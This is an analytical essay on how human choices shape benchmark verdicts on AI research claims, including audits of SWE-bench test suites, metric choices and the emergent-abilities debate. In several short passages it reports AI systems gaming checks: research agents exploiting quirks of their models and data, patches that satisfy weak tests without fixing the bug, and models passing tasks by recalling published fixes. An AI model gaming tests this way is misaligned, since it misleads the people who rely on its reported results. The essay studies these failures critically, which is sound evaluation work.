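# Human judgment inside outcome-based checks of research claims

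## What an outcome check is and where people make choices in it

A research claim is a statement that researchers ask others to accept on the strength of their work. In artificial intelligence, a claim might be that a new training method makes a model better at programming, or that another makes it lie less often. People check such claims in two broad ways. In an outcome check, the verdict comes from applying a fixed rule to a recorded result, such as whether a program passed its tests, whether a score went up, or which system won more comparisons. In a judgment-based check, the verdict is a person's or a model's assessment of the work itself. In peer review, for example, a referee reads a paper and decides whether its argument holds.

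Capabilities research tries to make AI systems able to do more. Alignment research tries to make them behave as people intend, and to find out whether they do. In both fields, people choose the tasks, write the tests, pick the metric and decide what the result shows. This is true even though outcome checks are commonly thought to suit capabilities research and mostly fail in alignment research, where the property of interest is hard to measure directly. Researchers can partly measure how much people's choices affect the verdict.

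The question of where people make choices in an outcome check is pressing because AI systems now run experiments faster than people can read about them. Fortune (2026) reported that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, left a program called autoresearch running overnight and found 37 finished experiments and, by his account, a 19% performance gain. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's Claude model spent 800 cumulative hours on one alignment problem, and the company concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that reviewers facing so many results will hurry and miss mistakes.

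*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes AI agents that produced far more training methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. The methods were judged on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. The paper says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This is accurate about how each method is scored, but the paper also has a human choose or build the benchmarks, so fallible human judgment enters at an earlier stage.

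### The range between the two kinds of check

Most real checks fall between the two. Running a program against tests is near one end, and a referee's opinion of a philosophical argument is near the other. A typical case in the middle uses a judge model, an AI model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. The judge model uses judgment to grade each answer against a rubric (a written account of what each grade requires), and a script averages the grades by a fixed rule. Some of Chen and colleagues' benchmarks match answers by rule, and others use a language model to grade free text.

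Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar range for research tasks. On crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, experts reliably agree on what counts as success. On fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, reasonable experts may disagree. They add that tasks that look crisp contain many judgment calls. For example, red teaming, the deliberate search for situations in which a model misbehaves, can end in a simple count of failures, but people still decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read each transcript.

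The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union cooperate, defines automated evaluation in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". This definition excludes people only from marking each answer.

### One claim, followed through the check

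Suppose a team reports that method A raises a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing software bugs, from 62% to 68%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark as 500 problems in Python, each with a body of code and a report of a bug in it. The model writes a patch, meaning a change to the code. The patch counts as a fix if it passes a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with what its developers intended. The increase is from 310 fixed bugs to 340, so the claim rests on a net difference of 30 bugs.

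To reach its conclusion, the team had to choose a construct, a sample of tasks, an oracle, a metric, a harness and its run conditions, a way to combine results, and an interpretation.

The construct is the property that the check is meant to measure. "Better at fixing software bugs" could mean better at finding the fault, repairing it without breaking anything else, or writing a patch that the software's maintainers would want to keep. Few teams specify which they mean. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that machine-learning researchers appear to go straight from a vague background concept to a measuring instrument. In the example, the team picks a benchmark, which then determines the construct by default. The International Network warns that the decision to automate creates a bias towards constructs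 that a machine can score. Making a patch readable is part of bug fixing as ordinarily understood, but a test suite will usually not check for it.

Someone then has to choose which bugs to include. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends tasks that people really do, and credits the original SWE-bench with using actual bug reports where many benchmarks resemble IQ puzzles. But the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public code collections, and most would take a human engineer less than an hour, so a team that cared about long repairs in a bank's private code would want a different sample. Evaluators may also run only part of a benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives scores on 484 of the 500 problems, the ones Epoch AI could validate on its own infrastructure. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) studies how to pick 10%, 20% or 50% of a benchmark's tasks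 when running all of them is too expensive.

The oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct, which here is a test suite written by people. It can accept a wrong patch (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false fail). Anthropic notes that some tasks in the original SWE-bench were impossible without outside information, such as the exact error message that the code should return. A model could fix such a bug perfectly and still fail because its message was worded differently. Human reviewers checked that the 500 problems in the Verified set were solvable, which itself took a great deal of judgment, but Epoch AI now labels that set "Flawed". The effect of these errors on the invented claim depends on how they are distributed between the two models. False fails that affect both models equally lower both scores and may not change the gap. If method A mainly teaches the model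 to satisfy tests that check too little, some of the thirty extra fixes are false passes.

A metric is the rule that turns individual results into the reported number. The usual choice for software repair is the success rate, the proportion of tasks on which the system passes the required tests. If the system makes several attempts at each bug, the team must also decide how to combine the results. Suppose the old model fixed a bug in two of five attempts and the new model fixes it in four. The average over attempts doubles from 40% to 80%. If one success is enough, both models score 100% and the metric shows no improvement. Both rules are defensible, since averaging measures reliability and the one-success rule measures whether the model can fix the bug at all.

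The harness is the software around the model during a test: its tools, memory, prompts and limits on time or spending. Some of the sources call it a scaffold. According to Epoch AI, which significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, the scaffold determines performance on this benchmark as much as the model's raw capabilities do. A harness can lower or raise a score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, notes that a strong model may do badly in a harness that offers it the wrong set of actions or overloads its working text. Stanford Scaling Intelligence, a university research group, took patches that several leading systems had written, applied a new method for selecting among them, and scored 66.2%, above the best of those systems alone. So the team must decide whether to run both models under identical conditions or to tune the conditions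 for each. The International Network holds that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that whether prompts and settings need to be identical depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the team spent a week tuning prompts for the new model and no time on the old one, some of the six points may come from the tuning.

Combining results means turning repeated runs, and perhaps several benchmarks or models, into one comparison with a stated uncertainty. In the invented example, that uncertainty depends on the method the team chooses. If the team treats 62% and 68% as scores from two independent samples of 500, the standard error of the difference is about 3.0 points, which puts the six-point gain almost exactly at the conventional 95% threshold. But both models attempted the same bugs, so the team could compare them bug by bug. If the new model fixed 50 bugs that the old one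 missed and missed 20 that the old one fixed, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points, and the gain is well above the 95% threshold. On a random fifth of the benchmark, the independent-samples method would give a standard error of about 6.7 points, larger than the gain. None of these figures accounts for the possibility that training again with method A would produce a somewhat different model. The team could also choose a more elaborate statistical model, such as the one that NIST, the US standards agency, applied to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. NIST found that this approach often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

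The last step is to interpret the result of 68% against 62%. The team tested one model on Python bugs in one harness, but the claim is about "a model" and "software bugs" in general. Somebody decided that it was safe to generalize, that method A caused the gain, and that six points are worth announcing.

Anthropic had to make the same sort of decision in its alignment project. Its agents were looking for better ways to train a strong model with a weak model as its teacher, and a method's score was the share of the performance gap between the teacher and an ideal student that it recovered. The agents reached 0.97 on small open models. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The company thought this might reflect the limits of an early trial that used simple scoring and tested a single idea,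 but it also conceded that the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given. A less charitable reader could accept all the same numbers and attribute the result almost entirely to that tendency.

### Before and after the result

Everything in the example up to the plan for combining results is a design choice, which people make before the outcome check runs. Interpretation is deciding what the result shows after seeing it. NIST's January 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, likewise separates setting objectives and running the evaluation from analysing and reporting the results. The International Network leaves interpretation out of its guide.

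Design choices and interpretations can be challenged in different ways. A sceptic who dislikes the team's harness can rerun the check with another, but one who thinks that Python bugs reveal little about bank software can only argue or build a different check. A team can also commit to its design choices before it knows the result, which it can't do with interpretation. Chen and colleagues make their agents write up each method and freeze the text before anyone sees a score, so that nobody can rationalise a finding afterwards.

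In practice, a team may change a check after seeing its result. Suppose the team sees 68%, looks through the failures, decides that ten of the bugs were unfair and removes them. It has then designed a second check knowing the result of the first. Tuning prompts raises the same problem, and the International Network calls tuning on the data used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. Its rule of thumb is to look closely at two to five items, tune on about 70–80% of the remaining material, and keep 20–30% untouched for the reported result.

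### Three questions about any choice

People use judgment throughout the seven steps of the check, but that alone settles very little. Their judgment affects the claim only where another competent person would have chosen differently and that difference would change the verdict.

Epoch AI chose to run 484 problems, though an evaluator with other infrastructure might well have kept all 500. For the invented claim, the worst case is that the 16 missing problems are all ones that only the new model fixed. The score would then rise from 310 to 324 out of 484, a gain of 2.9 points instead of six. If the team claims only that the measured score rises, the claim holds whichever 16 problems are dropped, but a claim of at least a five-point gain could fail because of this small technical decision.

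The choice of harness, however, might affect the result. Suppose a second team lets both models draft ten patches per bug and submit the most promising one, and both score 71%. Method A's advantage disappears under this harness, and competent people do use harnesses like it. A harness that cut the models off after five seconds would probably erase the advantage too, but that result wouldn't matter because no competent evaluator would choose such a harness.

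Empirical science has dealt with this problem for longer than AI evaluation has. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes the standard approach, which is to hold the data and the question fixed, vary the choices an analyst could reasonably make, and see how much the conclusions differ. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) extends this reasoning to the choice of benchmark and metric. The main risk it describes is selective reporting. AI agents can quickly generate many analyses that contain no major error yet support opposite conclusions, and someone can then publish whichever one suits them.

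Researchers seem to be poor judges of which of their choices matter. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reassessed ten published papers and found that many of the choices with the largest effect on the conclusions got little or no discussion. One paper did discuss such a choice, how to group related observations when calculating uncertainty, and stated that an alternative grouping left the results unchanged. On the paper's own data, every headline result lost statistical significance under that alternative. Ten papers is a small sample, and statistical data analysis differs from benchmark scoring, so these findings are a reason to test the choices in AI evaluations but don't show how fragile those evaluations are.

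Testing these choices one at a time may not be enough. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) stresses that choices of prompt, model, sampling settings, retries, answer processing and metric multiply. Three reasonable options for each would give 729 versions of the same experiment. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how much each decision influences a result, includes a constructed example in which some decisions are harmless on average but severely damaging in a few rare combinations. If a team varies only its harness, then only its metric, and the verdict stays the same both times, varying both together could still change it.

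## Test suites and answer keys: who decides what counts as correct

Researchers have audited the oracle in the SWE-bench example in unusual detail. The oracle is a test suite, written by a person who had to know, or think they knew, what the right behaviour was. This is easy to forget because a test suite normally returns the same result on the same patch every time.

Software engineers call the difficulty of deciding which outputs are correct the oracle problem. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, gave the name "oracle assumption" to the belief that a tester can tell whether a program's output is correct. The assumption fails when there is no known answer to check against, as when a program is the first to solve a problem, or when checking would take an impractical amount of work, as with ten million lines of simulation output. It can also fail when the tester misunderstands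 what the program should do and marks right outputs as wrong. This last case matters most for benchmarks, because the misunderstanding becomes part of the tests and affects every system scored with them.

A perfect oracle still checks only the cases that somebody chose to test. Suppose a program should return the absolute value of a number, and its tests check that it returns 3 for the inputs 3 and −3. A program that returns 3 for every input would pass. Bernot (1991) wrote that nobody can evaluate a set of tests without some hypotheses about the gap between passing them and being correct. Here the hypothesis might be that a program that is correct for one negative number is correct for all of them. This is reasonable if a competent programmer wrote the program in good faith, but much less so if the program came from an automated search for anything that would pass the tests.

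### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on a project's public page, and from the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers review and merge into the main version if they approve. It usually contains both a fix and tests for the fix. SWE-bench uses the human fix as the reference solution, or gold patch, and the tests as the oracle.

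OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark grades a model's patch. The model receives the issue and the unfixed code but not the tests, and the grader then runs two groups of tests on the patch. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. The pass-to-pass tests should pass both before and after the fix, so they catch damage to the rest of the software. The patch gets credit only if it passes every test in both groups.

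This procedure makes the gold patch correct by definition, since the tests that count are the ones it passes. Accidental details of the gold patch, such as the name its author gave a function, can also become requirements. The developers who wrote these tests wanted to check whether one particular change worked, and a test can do that well even if it can't distinguish every right solution from every wrong one.

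Later audits found that two further decisions had changed verdicts. The first was to run only the test files that the pull request modified. The second was to identify which tests passed by using a short hand-written program for each project to read the test run's printed output.

### How a right patch fails and a wrong patch passes

A correct fix can fail the tests (a false fail) if they check for something the issue doesn't require, and an incorrect fix can pass (a false pass) if they don't check for something it does require. Anyone can read the test code to see what it checks. Working out what the issue requires is harder, because somebody has to decide what a bug report implies, and the report is a few paragraphs that one person wrote to colleagues who already knew the software.

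OpenAI's two main examples from SWE-bench Verified are both false fails. One comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user reported that a companion program for drawing diagrams of code ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to say what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix included a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name, although the user's report never mentions it. A model can produce exactly the diagrams the user wanted but give its function a different name, and it will then fail with an import error before any test checks a diagram.

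The other comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is a solution, and a user pointed out that the function missed it. The task description contains only this complaint, but the developer's pull request resolved three separate issues with the function, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the issue in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

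Whether the tests or the description is at fault in the sympy case is partly a matter of taste. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI classed such problems as "wide tests". In a later audit it called the same category "underspecified prompts", which moves the blame from the tests to the description. The benchmark's owner could accordingly delete the tests for the two unmentioned issues or add those issues to the description. Either repair would make the task fair, but adding the issues would leave it much harder than deleting the tests would, so a model's score would depend on the owner's choice.

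*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a false pass from seaborn, a charting library. The issue requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test covers only the case where both inputs have missing values. One AI system submitted a patch that removes the missing values from each input separately and raises an error if the two no longer have the same length. The patch passes the test, but a user with a complete y and one missing value in x, which must be a common situation, would get the error.

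### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to deal with bad tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, with three of them reviewing each problem independently. They screened out problems with overly specific tests, ambiguous descriptions, or tests that failed because of the computer's setup. The final set contained 500 problems.

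In 2026 OpenAI re-examined 138 coding problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team re-verified any issue that an engineer raised. They found that 59.4% of the problems had material flaws in the tests or the description, serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked functionality that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

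The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard problems, not to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum for the full set because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The audit was also more likely to find tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones, because it selected problems that models keep failing. A problem with tests so weak that o3 always passed it would never have entered the sample.

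Three experts reviewed each problem and still let 82 of these through, which is a little disconcerting. This may be partly because a reviewer in 2024 had to imagine a correct solution that the tests would reject, while an auditor in 2026 could look at what strong models had submitted. If so, the quality of an oracle depends partly on which wrong verdicts people have had the chance to notice, and a suite that looks sound today may look worse after better models have attempted it.

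If the flawed problems had been impossible, scores would have stopped at 83.6%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, evidently because the release notes, or something like them, were in its training data. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. A bad test therefore lowers the scores of models that weren't trained on the answer, which gives an advantage to those that were. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

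OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, as reported in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents with access to each project's code repeatedly ran tests and investigated failures, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task independently before they could use the filter's analysis. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the second found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of "~30%".

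The two reviews agreed broadly but differed on much of the detail. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the defect categories that the agents' route assigned in 74% of cases. The engineers were also more likely to find several problems with one task. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers picked as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. The reviews' overall totals differ by 49 tasks, or 6.7% of the benchmark, which is more than the six-point gain that the invented team claimed for method A. Neither the engineers nor the agents looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed over, so both totals could be too low.

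A short calculation shows how these defects bear on the scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then 70% are sound. A model that solves every sound task scores 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must also have passed some broken ones. The smallest possible share of tasks that are both broken and passed is

30% + 80.3% − 100% = 10.3%,

or about 75 of the 731. With the agents' count of broken tasks the minimum is 7.7%, and with the engineers' count it is 14.4%. If the model failed any sound tasks, the true share is higher.

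Some of those passes are presumably false passes on tasks with weak tests, but weak tests can't explain them all. On the agents' figures, at least 56 broken tasks were passed, but weak tests are the main defect in only about 30. On the engineers' figures, the numbers are about 105 and 69. That leaves at least 26 passes by one count and 36 by the other on tasks with a different main defect, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description. A model might pass these by using real skill to guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or it might just remember the published fix, which the tasks weren't meant to measure. The pass rate doesn't distinguish the two. A task can therefore be broken and still possible to pass, and judging what 80.3% is worth requires looking at the individual tasks.

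### How many passing patches are wrong

Estimates of the false-pass rate in SWE-bench Verified vary a great deal, mainly because researchers have used different standards of correctness.

The easiest improvement is to run the tests that the grader skips. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took all 877 passing patches from three AI systems and ran every test file available in each project, except tests that only check coding style. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, and the systems' scores fell by 4.5 points. This result is hard to dispute because the projects' own developers wrote the tests and the gold patches pass them.

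Wang and colleagues then had a language model write new tests designed to give different results on the AI patch and the gold patch. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected a sample of 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 certainly correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

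Those 51 are probably the most informative part of the study. In one of them, a user got an error when saving a chart from the plotting library matplotlib in Python's own storage format. Both patches stop the error, but only the human patch keeps the chart's link to the drawing surface available after reloading. The user never said which behavior they wanted. There may be no fact about R here for a better test suite to capture unless somebody asks the maintainers.

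The estimated share of wrong patches depends heavily on how the undecided ones are counted. Wang and colleagues count only the certain errors and estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the three systems' scores by 6.4 points on average (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). If all the undecided patches were wrong as well, the same extrapolation would put the share at about 31%. The true share is presumably somewhere between, but nobody could determine where from the issue text alone.

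*UTBoost* checked whether false passes are spread evenly enough to leave the ranking of the systems unchanged. It uses a language model to write extra tests, runs them on both the gold patch and the AI patches, and reports any disagreement to two of the authors, who decide whether the original tests were inadequate. Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with insufficient tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of 300 tasks. They also found mistakes in the programs that read the test logs. For one Django task, the benchmark's list of required tests included "Regression for #9362", a comment that the log-reading program had mistaken for a test name. Such errors affected 54.2% of the tasks in Verified, though most changed no verdict.

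Together, the extra tests and the repaired log readers exposed 345 wrong patches that the benchmarks had counted as passes. Correcting these errors changed the rankings of 18 of 44 systems on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. Amazon's system had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of one called devlo with 54.2%. After Amazon's lost seven passes and devlo lost three, they tied at 53.6%. The results no longer supported a claim that Amazon's system was the better of the two, even though neither system had changed.

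*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a successor project with the same lead author, was far more aggressive. A language model first writes tests for the lines of code around the fix that existing tests never exercise. It then writes mutants, deliberately faulty versions of the gold patch that still pass, and adds tests to catch them. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is faulty or a correct alternative. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing patches (19.78%) from the top 30 systems on the Verified leaderboard. The leading system fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and dropped to fifth place, and the runner-up took the lead after falling from 77.40% to 65.40%.

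The same paper ran *UTBoost*'s tests on the same patches, and they rejected 105. *UTBoost* had strengthened the tests of 10 tasks and *SWE-ABS* those of 251. Since the patches and the issues were identical, the difference is entirely due to how thoroughly each method searched for errors. A search this thorough may also find errors that aren't there. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found that for 53 of them the new tests required peculiarities of the gold patch, the fault that produces false fails. They corrected those tests and kept them. Leaving out the 53 tasks would reduce the rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total, and the average fall in score from 14.6 points to 11.2. The headline figure therefore depends quite heavily on whether one trusts the hand corrections.

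Some of the remaining rejections are open to argument too. One Django task is to change how the software passes a password to a database program. The password must be passed as text, so the gold patch converts it first. The original test tries only a text password, but the new one tries other types, such as a whole number, and 25 patches fail because they skip the conversion. Yu and colleagues call these patches wrong, with some reason, since the program would crash if a user had entered a numeric password without quotation marks. But the issue as the paper presents it doesn't mention such passwords, and a different reviewer might well have grouped these patches with Wang and colleagues' 51 undecided cases.

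Researchers also differ on whether to look for false passes. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) note that academic submissions related to software engineering usually distinguish correct patches from those that only pass the tests, while papers written for an AI audience report only the passes. Scores from the two groups may therefore measure different things.

### Maintainers as the oracle

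An alternative to testing a patch to open-source software is to ask the project's maintainers whether they would accept it. OpenAI has moved some way toward this kind of judgment-based check. It points to its GDPval benchmark, in which domain experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. OpenAI describes the approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

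One group of researchers ran the comparison directly on SWE-bench Verified. They recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They either accepted each patch or requested changes because it didn't do its job, broke other code, or was too low in quality. In the main analysis, the researchers assumed that the maintainers would have rejected any patch that failed the tests.

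The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told which patches were whose. The projects had merged all of these patches years earlier, so a perfectly consistent reviewer would have accepted them all, but the maintainers accepted only 68%.

This baseline makes the study useful, but it also creates a new choice about whether to adjust the scores for it. The researchers treated 68% as the practical maximum and divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50%. Test scores were on average 24.2 points higher than maintainer scores after this adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and won the maintainers' acceptance on about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about 33%.

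Dividing by 68% is reasonable if the rejections of human patches reflect noise that would affect AI patches at the same rate. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were close calls. But a project's standards may have risen since it merged the patch, in which case some of the rejections weren't noise. The gap is large with or without the adjustment, but anyone who quotes a figure should say whether it is adjusted, because the adjustment changes it by more than ten points.

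Whether the gap is growing is much less certain. In the main analysis, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual threshold. Leaving out the adjustment raises the difference to 15.5 points a year. Including only models that were the best available when they came out reduces it to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero or negative. In scikit-learn alone, the trend is reversed. The researchers call their evidence on the trend weak, which seems right because, with five models, including or excluding one can change the conclusion.

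The choice of oracle affects any statistic based on its results. One example is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers got about 50 minutes when they judged success by the tests and about 8 minutes when they judged it by the maintainers' decisions.

The study argues against inferring from a score of 60% that a model can resolve 60% of real issues. It doesn't claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models, or that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after the maintainer's comments, and better prompting might have fixed many of the complaints about style. The review was also somewhat artificial, since the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated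 checks and might have recognised old patches from their own projects. The newest model in the study is now about a year old.

Maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests because they didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and others because they worked but ignored the project's conventions. The first kind are false passes by anyone's standard, but the second kind are false passes only if the tests are meant to measure whether a model writes code that the project would keep. The mix of the two varies between models in the study's breakdown. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was mostly in code quality.

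The study and the OpenAI audit also seem to disagree about false fails, but their findings can both be true. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and thought the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one case, while OpenAI found tests with this flaw in more than half of its hard problems. The 27 issues weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of almost one in five. Flawed tests also don't reject every valid patch, since a model may happen to choose the approach the tests require. The OpenAI audit is the better guide to how many tasks have this defect, because it set out to look for false fails and used many more reviewers.

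### Errors in answer keys

These difficulties may seem specific to software, where a bug can be fixed in many ways. If a benchmark question has a single right answer, such as a number, the grader only has to check whether a response matches the answer key, so nothing like the `get_annotation` problem would seem to arise.

Someone has to work out the answers in an answer key, and even specialists find this hard. Specialists wrote the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics, which many people treated as a reference point. The corrected version that Epoch AI released in June 2026, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had been a wrong answer in the key, a flawless mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. The real ceiling was probably higher, because an error in a problem doesn't necessarily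 make its listed answer wrong.

An answer key for a problem at the edge of research is close to Weyuker's case of a program written to find an unknown answer. Thousands of people can check the key to a school exam, but only a few may be able to notice a mistake in the key to a research problem, and they would need days to do it. If a model's answer differs from the key, either the model is wrong or the key contains an error that no one had noticed, and the answer is marked wrong in both cases.

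Agreement between a model and the answer key is more informative. If the answer is a long number that nobody could guess, and a model reaches it without having seen the key, then the model and the author are probably both right, unless they made the same mistake. Evaluators can therefore look for errors in the key by having a person first work through the problems on which several strong models agree with one another but disagree with the key. In mathematics, evaluators can also do without a key, because a proof checker can verify a formal proof step by step, though a person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

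## Metrics, thresholds and run conditions: one model, several scores

Even if every test and answer key were free of the flaws auditors have found, someone would still have to choose how to turn individual results into a score and under what conditions to run the model. These choices can change a score a lot while the model's behaviour stays the same, or nearly the same. Depending on the claim, a choice may change the size of a difference, reverse its direction, or have no effect.

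### Exact match and the number of errors

Suppose a task has L steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of getting every step right is p^L, and the expected number of errors is L(1 − p). With ten steps, raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts the exact-match rate, the share of tasks completed without error, from about 35% to about 60%, and cuts expected errors from 1 to 0.5 per task. A team could truthfully report a gain of about 25 points in exact match, a gain of five points in per-step accuracy, or half as many errors.

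The same gain in p adds far fewer percentage points to exact match when p starts lower. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 also removes half an error per task, but exact match rises only from about 0.1% to 0.25%. A team that reported only exact match would probably conclude that the model had not improved.

So far the metric affects only the size of the claim, because the exact-match score, p^L, always rises when the expected number of errors, L(1 − p), falls. When errors cluster, the metric can also change which model scores better. Suppose model A completes half its tasks perfectly and makes four errors in each of the others, while model B makes one error in every task. Model A scores 50% on exact match and model B scores 0%, but model A averages two errors per task to model B's one. The choice of average can matter in a similar way when a team combines several benchmarks, since a geometric mean multiplies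 the scores and so penalises one very low result far more than an ordinary average does.

### Sudden jumps in ability

This arithmetic was central to a 2023 dispute about whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly as they grow. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, recalls that he and his co-authors had defined "emergent abilities" a year earlier as abilities that small models lack and large models have. He considered them notable partly because they were hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. If dangerous abilities appeared the same way, tests on small models would give no warning.

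Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness came mainly from the metric. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's loss is lower when the model gives the right next token a higher probability, and loss tends to fall smoothly as models get larger. They estimated the probability p of a right token as e^(−loss), and the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right as p^L. They acknowledged that this was an approximation, since tokens aren't really independent.

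As an illustration, suppose the smallest model gets half its tokens right and each tenfold increase in size halves the loss. For a ten-token answer, the formulas give:

| Relative model size | Chance that a token is right | Expected errors | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 71% | 2.9 | 3% |
| 100 | 84% | 1.6 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 0.8 | 42% |

Errors fall steadily, while the exact-match score stays near zero for the two smaller models and then climbs. A short test makes the climb look more abrupt. On 100 questions, the smallest model has about a 91% chance of scoring zero, and that score is easy to misread as no ability.

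Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer, and the improvement became smooth. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on accuracy.

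They also found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That percentage alone could mislead, because it would also be high if most tasks used those two metrics anyway, although BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. Rescoring the same outputs is much better evidence, since only the metric changes.

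Later work supports the mathematical point but limits how much it explains. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a score with a threshold can jump while the model's underlying confidence rises gradually. But several groups have found sharp changes even in scores without a threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the right answer on multiple-choice exams, and found that performance still began to improve only after the training loss had dropped below a certain level.

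*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained from different random starting points, and their results on addition still fell into separate clusters under a continuous metric. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) elicited abilities early by patching a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. That result is hard to explain as an effect of scoring.

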